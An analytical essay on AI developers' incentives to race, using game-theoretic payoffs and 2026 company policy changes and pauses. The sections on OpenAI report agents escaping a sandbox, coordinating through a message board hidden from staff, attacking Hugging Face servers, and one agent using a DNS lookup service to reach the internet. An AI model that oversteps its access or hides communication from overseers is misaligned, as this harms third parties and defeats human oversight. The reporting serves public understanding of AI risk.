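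The same payoffs determine how confident a side must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. Let W be 10, D be 90 and q be 20 percent. Building while the rival holds back has an expected payoff of 8 − 18 = −10, so holding back is better by 10. If the rival builds, holding back is worse by 8. A side should therefore hold back if it is at least 44 percent confident that its rival will, since 0.44 × 10 is about equal to 0.56 × 8. The confidence needed falls as the danger rises, from 81 percent at a q of 12 percent to 33 percent at a q of 25 percent.

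The value of second place changes the answer a great deal. With q at 20 percent, and with W and D as before, the confidence needed is:

| Value of losing to a rival's safe AI | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 5 (half as good as winning) | 17% |
| −10 (as bad as winning is good) | 44% |
| −30 | 62% |
| −90 (as bad as a catastrophe) | 80% |

Aschenbrenner's fears belong near the bottom of the table, and companies probably belong near the top, because coming second harms them less. Two companies should therefore trust each other more easily than two hostile states do. But more than two companies are at the frontier. If each of four rivals had an independent 80 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all four would do so would be only 41 percent.

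The model assumes that only the first superintelligence can cause a catastrophe. If the loser's AI were just as dangerous, a second project would add its own risk. With two independent risks of 20 percent, the chance of catastrophe rises to 36 percent. Joining a rival's race would then have a payoff of −32.4, compared with −26 for holding back. With D at nine times W, holding back would be the best selfish choice at any q above about 11 percent, whatever the rival did.

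The other assumption is that q stays the same whether one side builds or both do. But a side that builds alone could take its time. If this lowered its risk from 20 percent to 5 percent, building alone would be worth 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, so it would be tempted to break the halt, though not to hurry. Self-interest might therefore undermine a complete ban on building but support an agreement to go slowly.

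### Executives' estimates and the threshold

For any estimate of the danger, the formula shows how large D must be relative to W for a shared halt to be worth keeping. If the danger is 10 percent, a catastrophe must be more than nine times as bad as winning is good. At 20 percent, roughly Musk's figure, it must be more than four times as bad, and at 25 percent, the top of Amodei's range, more than three times. Most people would consider extinction bad enough to meet these conditions. By their own estimates of the danger, these executives should want to stop if they could be sure that everyone else would.

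Their estimates aren't quite the q in the formula, though. They cover disasters less final than extinction, which would make D smaller. They also apply to the whole world, and the founders of these companies tend to think they are more careful than their rivals. An executive who thought the industry's risk was 20 percent, but his own company's only 5 percent, would gain by breaking a shared halt unless a catastrophe were more than 19 times as bad as winning is good. A flattering belief about one's own company can thus turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Hurrying would then be a rational, self-interested choice based on a mistaken belief.

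Self-interest can explain fairly well why a developer continues while its rivals continue. It is a much weaker explanation for why anyone who accepts these estimates would refuse a halt that all the other developers were certain to keep. Self-interest would explain that refusal only if W were very large.

### A much longer life as the prize

W can be very large for someone who hopes that AI will end ageing. In 2022, Grace described why such a person might be tempted to hurry. If AGI arrives a little later, future generations lose almost nothing, but people alive now might die just before they could have lived for centuries.

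Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how much risk the hope of a longer life could justify. He considers only the interests of people already alive, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The average person has about 40 years left. If AI medicine kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If q is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once rather than never increases average life expectancy when (1 − q) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any q below about 97 percent.

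This is the stag hunt threshold with different values. A catastrophe takes away 40 years of life and success adds 1,360, so W/(W + D) is 1,360/1,400, or 97 percent. Someone who cares only about living longer would gain 34 times as much from success as they would lose in a catastrophe. If AI added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33 percent, which is still above Amodei's and Musk's estimates.

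But comparing building AGI now with never building it doesn't help much in deciding whether to hurry. Suppose a forty-year-old executive has a 0.3 percent chance of dying in the next year and thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent. Waiting a year lowers his chance of reaching the much longer life AGI might bring by about 0.24 percentage points. If a year of safety work cuts the risk from 20 percent to 19, he gains about four times as much as he loses by waiting. For an eighty-year-old with a 6 percent chance of dying that year, the risk would need to fall by about 4.8 points to make up for the wait. The wish for a much longer life is therefore a good selfish reason to want AGI within a few decades, but it gives a healthy middle-aged person little reason to rush to get it a few months sooner.

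Bostrom also finds that some delay is often worthwhile. The best delay is short if safety research progresses very quickly or hardly at all, and longer if progress is moderate. He usually calculates a best delay of less than ten years, unless the danger starts very high and falls slowly. In many cases, he recommends moving quickly until AGI is possible, then pausing briefly before using it fully.

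His model may overstate the risk of waiting. It uses a constant yearly chance of dying before AGI, which is 2.5 percent for people with an average of 40 years left. Only about 0.7 percent of people actually die each year, because most deaths come late in life. The lower figure is a better estimate of the risk during a delay of one or two years.

Other medical progress would also reduce the value of hurrying. Grace suggests that narrow AI systems built for medicine might greatly lengthen life without the dangers of AGI. If so, an executive who wants to live longer could fund those systems and postpone AGI.

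Most people want more than a long life for themselves. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter mentions wanting one's children to be happy and the world not to end. Someone replying agrees that concern for children favours waiting, but notes that concern for parents favours speed. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and includes Bostrom's paper in that criticism. This moral objection could be right even if the selfish calculation were correct, because nobody may have the right to impose a gamble, even one that lengthens the average life.

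### Valuing the far future

W might also be very large for a leader who cares about what happens long after his death. One commenter on the stag hunt post argues that a catastrophe only kills everyone, whereas the winner could use the resources of a large part of the universe according to its own values. On this view, W might be larger than D.

That conclusion depends on what happens after a halt. The model gives a halt a value of zero, which assumes that nobody would ever build superintelligence afterwards. If people could build it later and more safely, a catastrophe now would destroy that future too, and D would grow along with W. Suppose a good long-term future is worth V, and building now has a 75 percent chance of reaching it, while waiting has an 80 percent chance. Waiting is then better by 0.05V however large V is, so caring more about the future does not favour speed.

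Speed would attract someone who thought that only his own side would use the future well. The same commenter doubts that belief, since most of a person's values would probably survive a victory by a rival who shared many of them. Grace similarly thinks that most people, given vast intelligence to help them, would be about equally likely to create a good world. A friend in her 2022 essay replies that some winners might permanently lock in foolish values before they had time to think. An executive who agrees with the friend, and believes that only he is wise enough to avoid this, has a reason to race that he would probably call altruistic.

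### The case against racing between states

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is bad even for the country most likely to win. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs in three steps. Each column below gives one country's payoff for an outcome.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
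|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The dangers in the first step include AI that escapes control, deliberate misuse, a preventive war, a series of social breakdowns and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Solving alignment would directly address only the first. If the five risks were independent and each had a 3 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 14 percent, and removing one would still leave more than 11 percent. A race also makes safety research less useful. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, and a test that reveals a danger achieves little if competition keeps developers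 from stopping.

The second step is to question Aschenbrenner's claim about military dominance. A small lead may not be enough for dominance, and a country that is behind can steal the leader's model or sabotage or bomb its data centres. Very rapid self-improvement by AI might produce a large lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of the AI.

The hope for mutual restraint rests mostly on the third step. After the second, a state does equally well by racing alone or by holding back together with its rival. Mutual restraint becomes strictly better only once cooperation adds benefits, such as shared safety research and a lower risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't estimate how likely such cooperation is. They also take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race, because they think that no rival is certain to race and that racing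 makes a rival more likely to do so.

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues similarly that Aschenbrenner's account makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. China shows little sign of racing so far, but a race that began through a misunderstanding could become real, giving leaders good reason to fear each other.

Root (2026) reaches a less hopeful result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which starts from a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth in this model, but both countries choose sabotage. A prisoner's dilemma almost guarantees this kind of result, so the model isn't evidence that the real payoffs have that form.

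Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, with Dung among them, derive the conditions for a pause instead of assuming them. A state that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses takes full precautions and may still win later. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs C. Suppose the winner takes everything, the states are equally capable, and the more capable state would usually win. Their formulas then give three ranges:

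- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, both pausing and both racing are equilibria.
- If C is above 8.9, each state does better by pausing even if the other races.

A gap between the states creates a different difficulty. If one state has an 80 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, it should match a pause at almost any value of C. The state that is behind should do so only if C is above about 3.1, because it has more to gain by cutting corners. Roussel and colleagues think that fear of losing control of AI is rising, which would make a pause easier. Their evidence is mostly public statements, opinion polls and new government institutes, none of which shows what a government would give up.

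### Measurements that would settle the matter

Whether hurrying is in developers' own interest depends on a few quantities that researchers could measure much better than they have. The most important is probably how much an extra year of safety research reduces the danger. To estimate this, developers could give safety teams different amounts of time with comparable models, then have outsiders count the serious faults each team missed. If the teams with more time missed at least as many, waiting would have little value. However, this test would measure progress only on today's faults, and the faults in superintelligence might be different.

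Researchers could also ask executives, in confidence, about their own payoffs. An estimate of the danger reveals little without the values of W and D, so it would be better to ask what chance of catastrophe executives would accept in order to win, compared with a world where nobody built superintelligence for ten years. Separate questions could cover finishing second, the prospect of a longer life, and their own company's risk. Executives might slant their answers, but the answers could still show whether they think they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

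Trust can also be partly measured. Inspectors could test how long a developer can hide a large training run, and governments could compare that time with the lead a secret project would gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think large data centres are fairly easy to monitor, but expect better algorithms and chips eventually to make them unnecessary for dangerous work. Aschenbrenner's fear of a breakout would be much better founded if a country could gain a decisive lead by hiding a project for three months than if it had to hide one for three years.

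Experiments can test whether people hurry even when it is against their own interest. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely get 2 each per round, and two who both develop safely get 1. Unsafe development also builds up a risk for the player who chooses it. If that risk can rise above about 13 percent, two safe players do better over the whole game than two unsafe ones, although the unsafe choice still gives a player more in each round. In the experiment, falling behind drove players towards unsafe choices. Researchers could raise the risk until the unsafe choice left a player worse off whatever the other did. If players who were behind still chose it, self-interest could no longer explain their hurry.

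## What companies did when the pressure on them changed

In 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause, OpenAI twice stopped part of its training, and the heads of several rival companies asked for a slower pace. These events can be used to test the five explanations because they show how developers act when a safety promise becomes harder to keep or a danger becomes clearer.

| Explanation | When a safety promise becomes expensive | When the danger becomes harder to deny |
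|---|---|---|
| Private gain | Drops it if breaking it costs less than keeping it | Slows only enough to protect sales, recruitment and the share price |
| Competition | Drops it unless rivals make the same promise | Asks for a limit on everyone and slows little alone |
| Momentum | Keeps the wording but works around it | Stops briefly after a shock, then resumes the old course |
| Sincere belief | Drops it only if keeping it would make the world less safe | Slows even at a large cost |
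| Error or pathological motives | Persuades itself that the promise doesn't apply | Overlooks early signs, or carries on regardless |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It listed levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that no AI company had published such a framework before, and that 11 others have since adopted similar ones.

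Anthropic's promise on safeguards always had an exception, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The company would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

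Some employees nevertheless described the promise as firm. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz quotes both men in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

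Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026, without the promise to pause. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons. But security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" its recommendations for the industry "unilaterally".

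Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic changed the starting point for future safeguards. It didn't weaken any already in place. The old policy set a high standard that Anthropic could lower if competitors didn't match it. Under the new one, Anthropic begins with a lower standard and will raise it only if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with a report on the risks of its models, published every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it says are not hard commitments. It can justify a dangerous model partly by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous too, but its board and the trust that chooses most of the board must then approve the report. This at least makes it harder for a few executives to use the argument quietly.

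### When Anthropic would still wait

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic lists the situations in which it would still delay a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
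- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

These rules resemble a good strategy in a stag hunt, which is to hold back as long as the others do. But they don't require a delay when the race is close and even one competitor is careless, which is probably the most likely situation and the most dangerous. The most reckless company then sets the standard, as in Polborn's model. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions apply, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

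### Were rivals the cause or the excuse?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Futurism. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

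Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave additional reasons. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had crossed a danger threshold could force Anthropic to stop, so employees had an incentive to conclude that the model hadn't. Karnofsky had felt this pressure, though he didn't think it had led to unreasonable decisions. He also believed that the strongest security standards were impossible to meet in the time available, and that a company shouldn't bind itself to rules whose effects it couldn't foresee.

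Karnofsky doubted that a pause by Anthropic would persuade anyone else to stop. He expected that for a long time the evidence would be too weak to show that AI was safe or to convince governments that it was dangerous. He thought some competitors would see a pause as an opportunity. His view is gloomier than the one in the policy, where Anthropic describes a collective action problem that common standards could solve.

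The critics mostly accepted that the old promise was unworkable. Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon it but should never have published it, and should answer for breaking it. Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting the change openly instead of waiting until it wanted to release a dangerous model. But he argued that people had relied on the promise when deciding whether to support Anthropic, and that breaking it would make future agreements between companies harder. Ruben Bloom, another critic, saw the broken promise as part of a pattern. Anthropic employees had reassured him in 2022 that the company wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities, and when it did, they offered the scaling policy as the new reassurance.

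Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* links the change to a pressure campaign by the Pentagon, which was using Anthropic's models. That pressure may have affected when Anthropic announced the change, but it probably wasn't the cause, because Karnofsky had been arguing for a new policy for about a year.

Competition is probably part of the cause, but it can't explain the whole change. The old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them. That exception didn't allow Anthropic to cross a danger threshold first, but the new policy does. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while careless ones carried on, had "not yet arisen". By April, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead. A company in that position can reasonably fear that others will catch up, but it can't say they forced its decision.

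If Anthropic sincerely thought competition was the problem, it should have campaigned for rules that bound everyone. Williams and Freund thought its efforts in early 2026 fell short of that. Its chief executive called for much stronger rules later that year, which makes the competition explanation more believable.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is also consistent with private gain. A pause would have been extremely expensive, whereas breaking the promise led mainly to bad press and some loss of trust. Engadget reported that Chris Painter, the director of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worried that the flexible policy could have a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a fixed limit, Anthropic could accept slightly more risk each time, much as NASA did with its damaged seals.

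### OpenAI's clause about competitors

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had made its own safeguards conditional on what other developers did. It updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles models that could cause severe harm, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed and that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully add to it. It also promised to announce any change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

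This clause is stricter than Anthropic's new policy in one respect, because OpenAI can use it only after a rival has released something. If every company followed such a rule honestly, none would be the first to lower its standards. But if a single company ignored the rule, the others could lower their standards too. Suppose careful companies have safeguards that score 8 out of 10, and a careless one releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 3. Each careful company could then weaken its safeguards to just above 3 and still keep its promise to be safer than the careless one, provided it could argue that this added little to the danger.

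That same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it allowed for safety testing. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with a newer model, o3. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months in, so a week-long test might well have missed them. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both explanations could be true, but only competition explains well why OpenAI would use the time saved to release sooner instead of testing more.

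### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing unreleased models. From 11 to 13 July, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and took full control of at least one. CTech reports that OpenAI took several more days to realise its own agents were responsible, and that it told the public on 21 July.

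The agents had worked together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, adds that OpenAI had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest. OpenAI later admitted that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Ordinary error explains this part well. OpenAI had strong reasons not to let its models attack another company, and it missed the signs because it didn't expect them where they appeared.

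OpenAI then paused some work on its most advanced models, which a simple account of greed or momentum wouldn't predict. It stopped these models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also halted reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for two weeks for the newest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August.

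Altman said that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. OpenAI paused the most dangerous part of its work but continued smaller training runs and work on products for customers.

The costs are hard to estimate. Experts told Forlini that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is less than seven hours of revenue at the rate OpenAI had expected to reach by the end of 2025. The delay to its research probably cost far more. OpenAI also expected its new monitoring to add about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and this extra computing would continue after the pause ended.

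Under one of the new rules, if the monitoring system reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI's teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are supposed to stop the work. The teams therefore have to justify continuing, whereas companies that run on fixed schedules usually make people justify a delay.

### Astra and the promise OpenAI kept

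The second cause of the pause was Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing to release and that hadn't taken part in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that it would do so. Anthropic had given up a similar promise to pause six months earlier.

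This suggests that a written promise can change what a company does even when its rivals don't stop. However, the attack on Hugging Face made the promise much harder for OpenAI to ignore. Two weeks after the public learned that its agents had broken into another company, OpenAI could hardly have released a possibly more dangerous model as if nothing had happened.

The delay was also short. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released Astra that same week, less than a month after the first warning. If the new safeguards were good enough, OpenAI had kept its promise and had no reason to wait longer. But OpenAI made that judgment itself, while it was rewriting the framework.

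Anthropic didn't join OpenAI's pause. On 14 August it published a 186-page report and argued that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that the two companies had reversed their usual roles. Anthropic's decision is weak evidence against competition as the main cause of companies' speed, because a company that hurries only for fear of its rivals should slow down when one of them does. But OpenAI's pause was partial and brief, so Anthropic had little reason to expect OpenAI to stay slow.

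Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI also had to keep its staff after several senior safety employees had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause, more researchers would have left. Self-interest may therefore have favoured a pause, which makes it harder to tell how much OpenAI's leaders cared about the danger itself, though Freedman also thought the company was making a genuine effort.

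### The second pause

On 20 September another OpenAI agent got out of its sandbox. It was working on a test of its ability to search for information and wasn't supposed to have internet access. But it could reach a service that looks up website addresses, and used this to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI revealed the escape five days later and again paused training of its most advanced models. Kahn (2026) concludes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the improvements OpenAI made after the first attack were insufficient.

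This breach was far less harmful than the attack on Hugging Face, yet OpenAI paused again. A company growing used to danger would be expected to let smaller problems pass. OpenAI may have become more cautious, or public attention may have made it afraid to look careless. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the pause only hours after disclosing that other agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites.

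OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as new problems appeared. The government wasn't forcing it to stop. President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The two pauses show that a frontier developer can interrupt its training without collapsing, so momentum doesn't make the race unstoppable. But each followed an embarrassing failure, as the theory of momentum would predict, so they don't show that OpenAI would stop because of a danger that hadn't yet caused an incident.

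### What the employees asked for

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack. It asked for tools to slow AI development later if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this distinction helped the letter attract so many people. Nate Soares complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the risk of extinction, which it doesn't mention.

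According to a count made that evening, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's employees were less than four months from an offering that would make most of them rich, so greed is a poor explanation for their higher rate. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI.

The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Kaplan also signed, five months after explaining why Anthropic wouldn't promise to stop alone. His two positions are consistent if competition is the obstacle, since the letter asks for a way to slow everyone at once. Geoff Penington of OpenAI seems to want slower progress even though he is paid to speed it up. He had once wished it were easier to find large improvements in training, but wrote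 that "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to slow it, but did not commit to any specific action. Altman said on a podcast that same day that OpenAI might need to pace its work, according to Forkast.

### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, four weeks after Anthropic had argued that it didn't need to pause, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing a slower pace for the whole industry. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet. He wrote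 that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own incident.

His plan has three steps, of which Anthropic promised to take only the first alone:

- Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise prevent it.
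- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an agreement to slow down breaks if a company can secretly build a lead. Evaluators who work inside a company would make this harder, so letting them in could make a slowdown easier. But letting them in doesn't itself slow anything, because a company could train models at full speed while they watch.

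Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's call. The plan didn't require them to delay any model before they reached an agreement. OpenAI's second pause began less than two weeks later, but the escape on 20 September explains the pause better than Altman's support does. Musk's support was more surprising, since Mowshowitz had noticed that employees of Musk's company were conspicuously missing from the July letter.

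On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test them, and accept evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself without human guidance, and slow frontier AI development as a whole. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he wanted the law to stop companies from training or releasing models that reached dangerous levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

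This last proposal is close to the promise that Anthropic abandoned in February, except that it would apply to everyone. Competition explains better than the other accounts why Anthropic would both drop the promise and ask the government to impose a similar one. A company that only wanted to be free of the promise would have no reason to ask the government to reimpose it, unless it expected the request to fail.

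### Six weeks

Amodei also announced that Anthropic was already delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

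Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. This probably overstates the effect of the delay, since other research can continue while the training run waits. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even if all its work had stopped for six weeks, it would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the earlier speed.

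The delay is still the best evidence so far that sincere concern affects what a frontier developer does. No accident had preceded it, and no law, agreement or Anthropic policy required it. The policy's appendix on competitors requires the company to wait only if it is clearly ahead or if all its rivals have contained the danger, and Amodei describes a close race. Anthropic therefore chose in November to do what it had refused to commit to in February. The delay also weakens Kaplan's argument, because Anthropic evidently thought that waiting on its own could do some good.

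The delay didn't obviously cost shareholders anything. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, adding about $3.5 billion to the value of Amodei's stake. The rise may have had other causes, but investors clearly didn't panic. Better protection against theft also serves the company's commercial interests. Private gain and sincere concern may both have favoured this delay, and a much longer one would make it easier to tell the two motives apart.

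Mowshowitz had set such a test in April, when he promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. Six weeks is a real delay, but probably too short to count. In a later essay, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. Amodei still rejects a general pause, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Unlike Anthropic's 2023 promise, this one has no threshold that an outsider could check.

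### Limits that suit the leader

Limiting the speed of all companies can help one that is already ahead, because its rivals would find it harder to overtake. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. His proposals are therefore weaker evidence of his motives than the training delay, which gave rivals time to catch up.

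This suspicion fits some supporters better than others. Musk's company is not in the lead, so an equal slowdown would tend to keep it behind. The company could still gain from a rule that slowed only the most capable models, because it would be free to catch up until it reached the limit. So companies in different positions can support the same proposal for selfish reasons, and they may stop agreeing once someone has to write down the details.

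Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. If a rival released a much stronger model before then and Anthropic still waited, competition would explain that decision much less well than it explains the February policy.

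## Why companies oppose rules that would bind their rivals too

A developer that hurries only because its rivals do should welcome a rule that slows them all. In Gan's model, racing labs would gain from such a rule even if they ignored harm to the public. Yet in 2025 and 2026, some of the richest people in the AI industry paid for campaigns against strict state rules that would have covered every large developer. Either competition isn't the only reason developers hurry, or these funders doubted that the rules would apply equally in practice.

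### What an equal rule can cost

A rule that binds all companies equally helps a company only if that company saves more by not racing than it loses in sales. Suppose each of three developers spends $12 billion a year just to keep up with the other two, and a rule slows all three enough to make that spending unnecessary. If the delay costs each developer $8 billion in sales, each is $4 billion better off and should support the rule. If it costs each $20 billion, each is $8 billion worse off, even though none has fallen behind the others.

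American rules also don't bind foreign rivals. How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead. If Chinese developers were eight months behind, a three-month delay would leave American developers five months ahead, while a year's delay would put them behind.

Complying with different state laws is another cost. A large developer can easily afford to fill in similar forms for ten states, but conflicting duties are harder to handle because the company must either follow the strictest state's rules everywhere or sell different products in different states.

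Some opponents accept that AI is risky but don't trust a regulator to deal with it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and many others. Each group could press a central AI regulator to protect its own work. A company might therefore accept a particular safety test and still oppose creating an agency that could later use its powers for other purposes.

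### A few companies and a large public

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often get the regulation they want. A few companies with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of people who each have a little at stake.

Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $2 billion each and would be worth $60 to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain about $20 billion, twice what the companies would lose. But each company could sensibly spend hundreds of millions of dollars to stop the rule, while a citizen who would gain $60 has little reason even to read the bill.

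There is some evidence that businesses influence regulation more than others do. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Yackee studied about 30 US federal rules and nearly 1,700 public comments on them. They found that comments from businesses influenced the final rules, but comments from others didn't.

Stigler thought that industries sometimes support regulation. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states once set for trucks, which helped the railways by holding back a competitor. His theory therefore predicts that AI companies will fight rules that cost them money and seek rules that keep competitors out.

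*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials have to ask those companies how it works. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* replies that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. Both could be right, since an industry can also capture policy by making sure there are few rules.

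For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who were mostly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. Fifteen of them mentioned companies' influence over which issues officials discuss, 13 mentioned direct advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. These are informed suspicions, and the interviews can't show how often the influence changed a law.

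### From SB 1047 to a fight over state law

Sam Altman has supported regulation in general more readily than particular rules. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful AI models. Eight days later, he said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI law being drafted there, though he soon said the company had no plans to leave. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that by May 2025 he was asking the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

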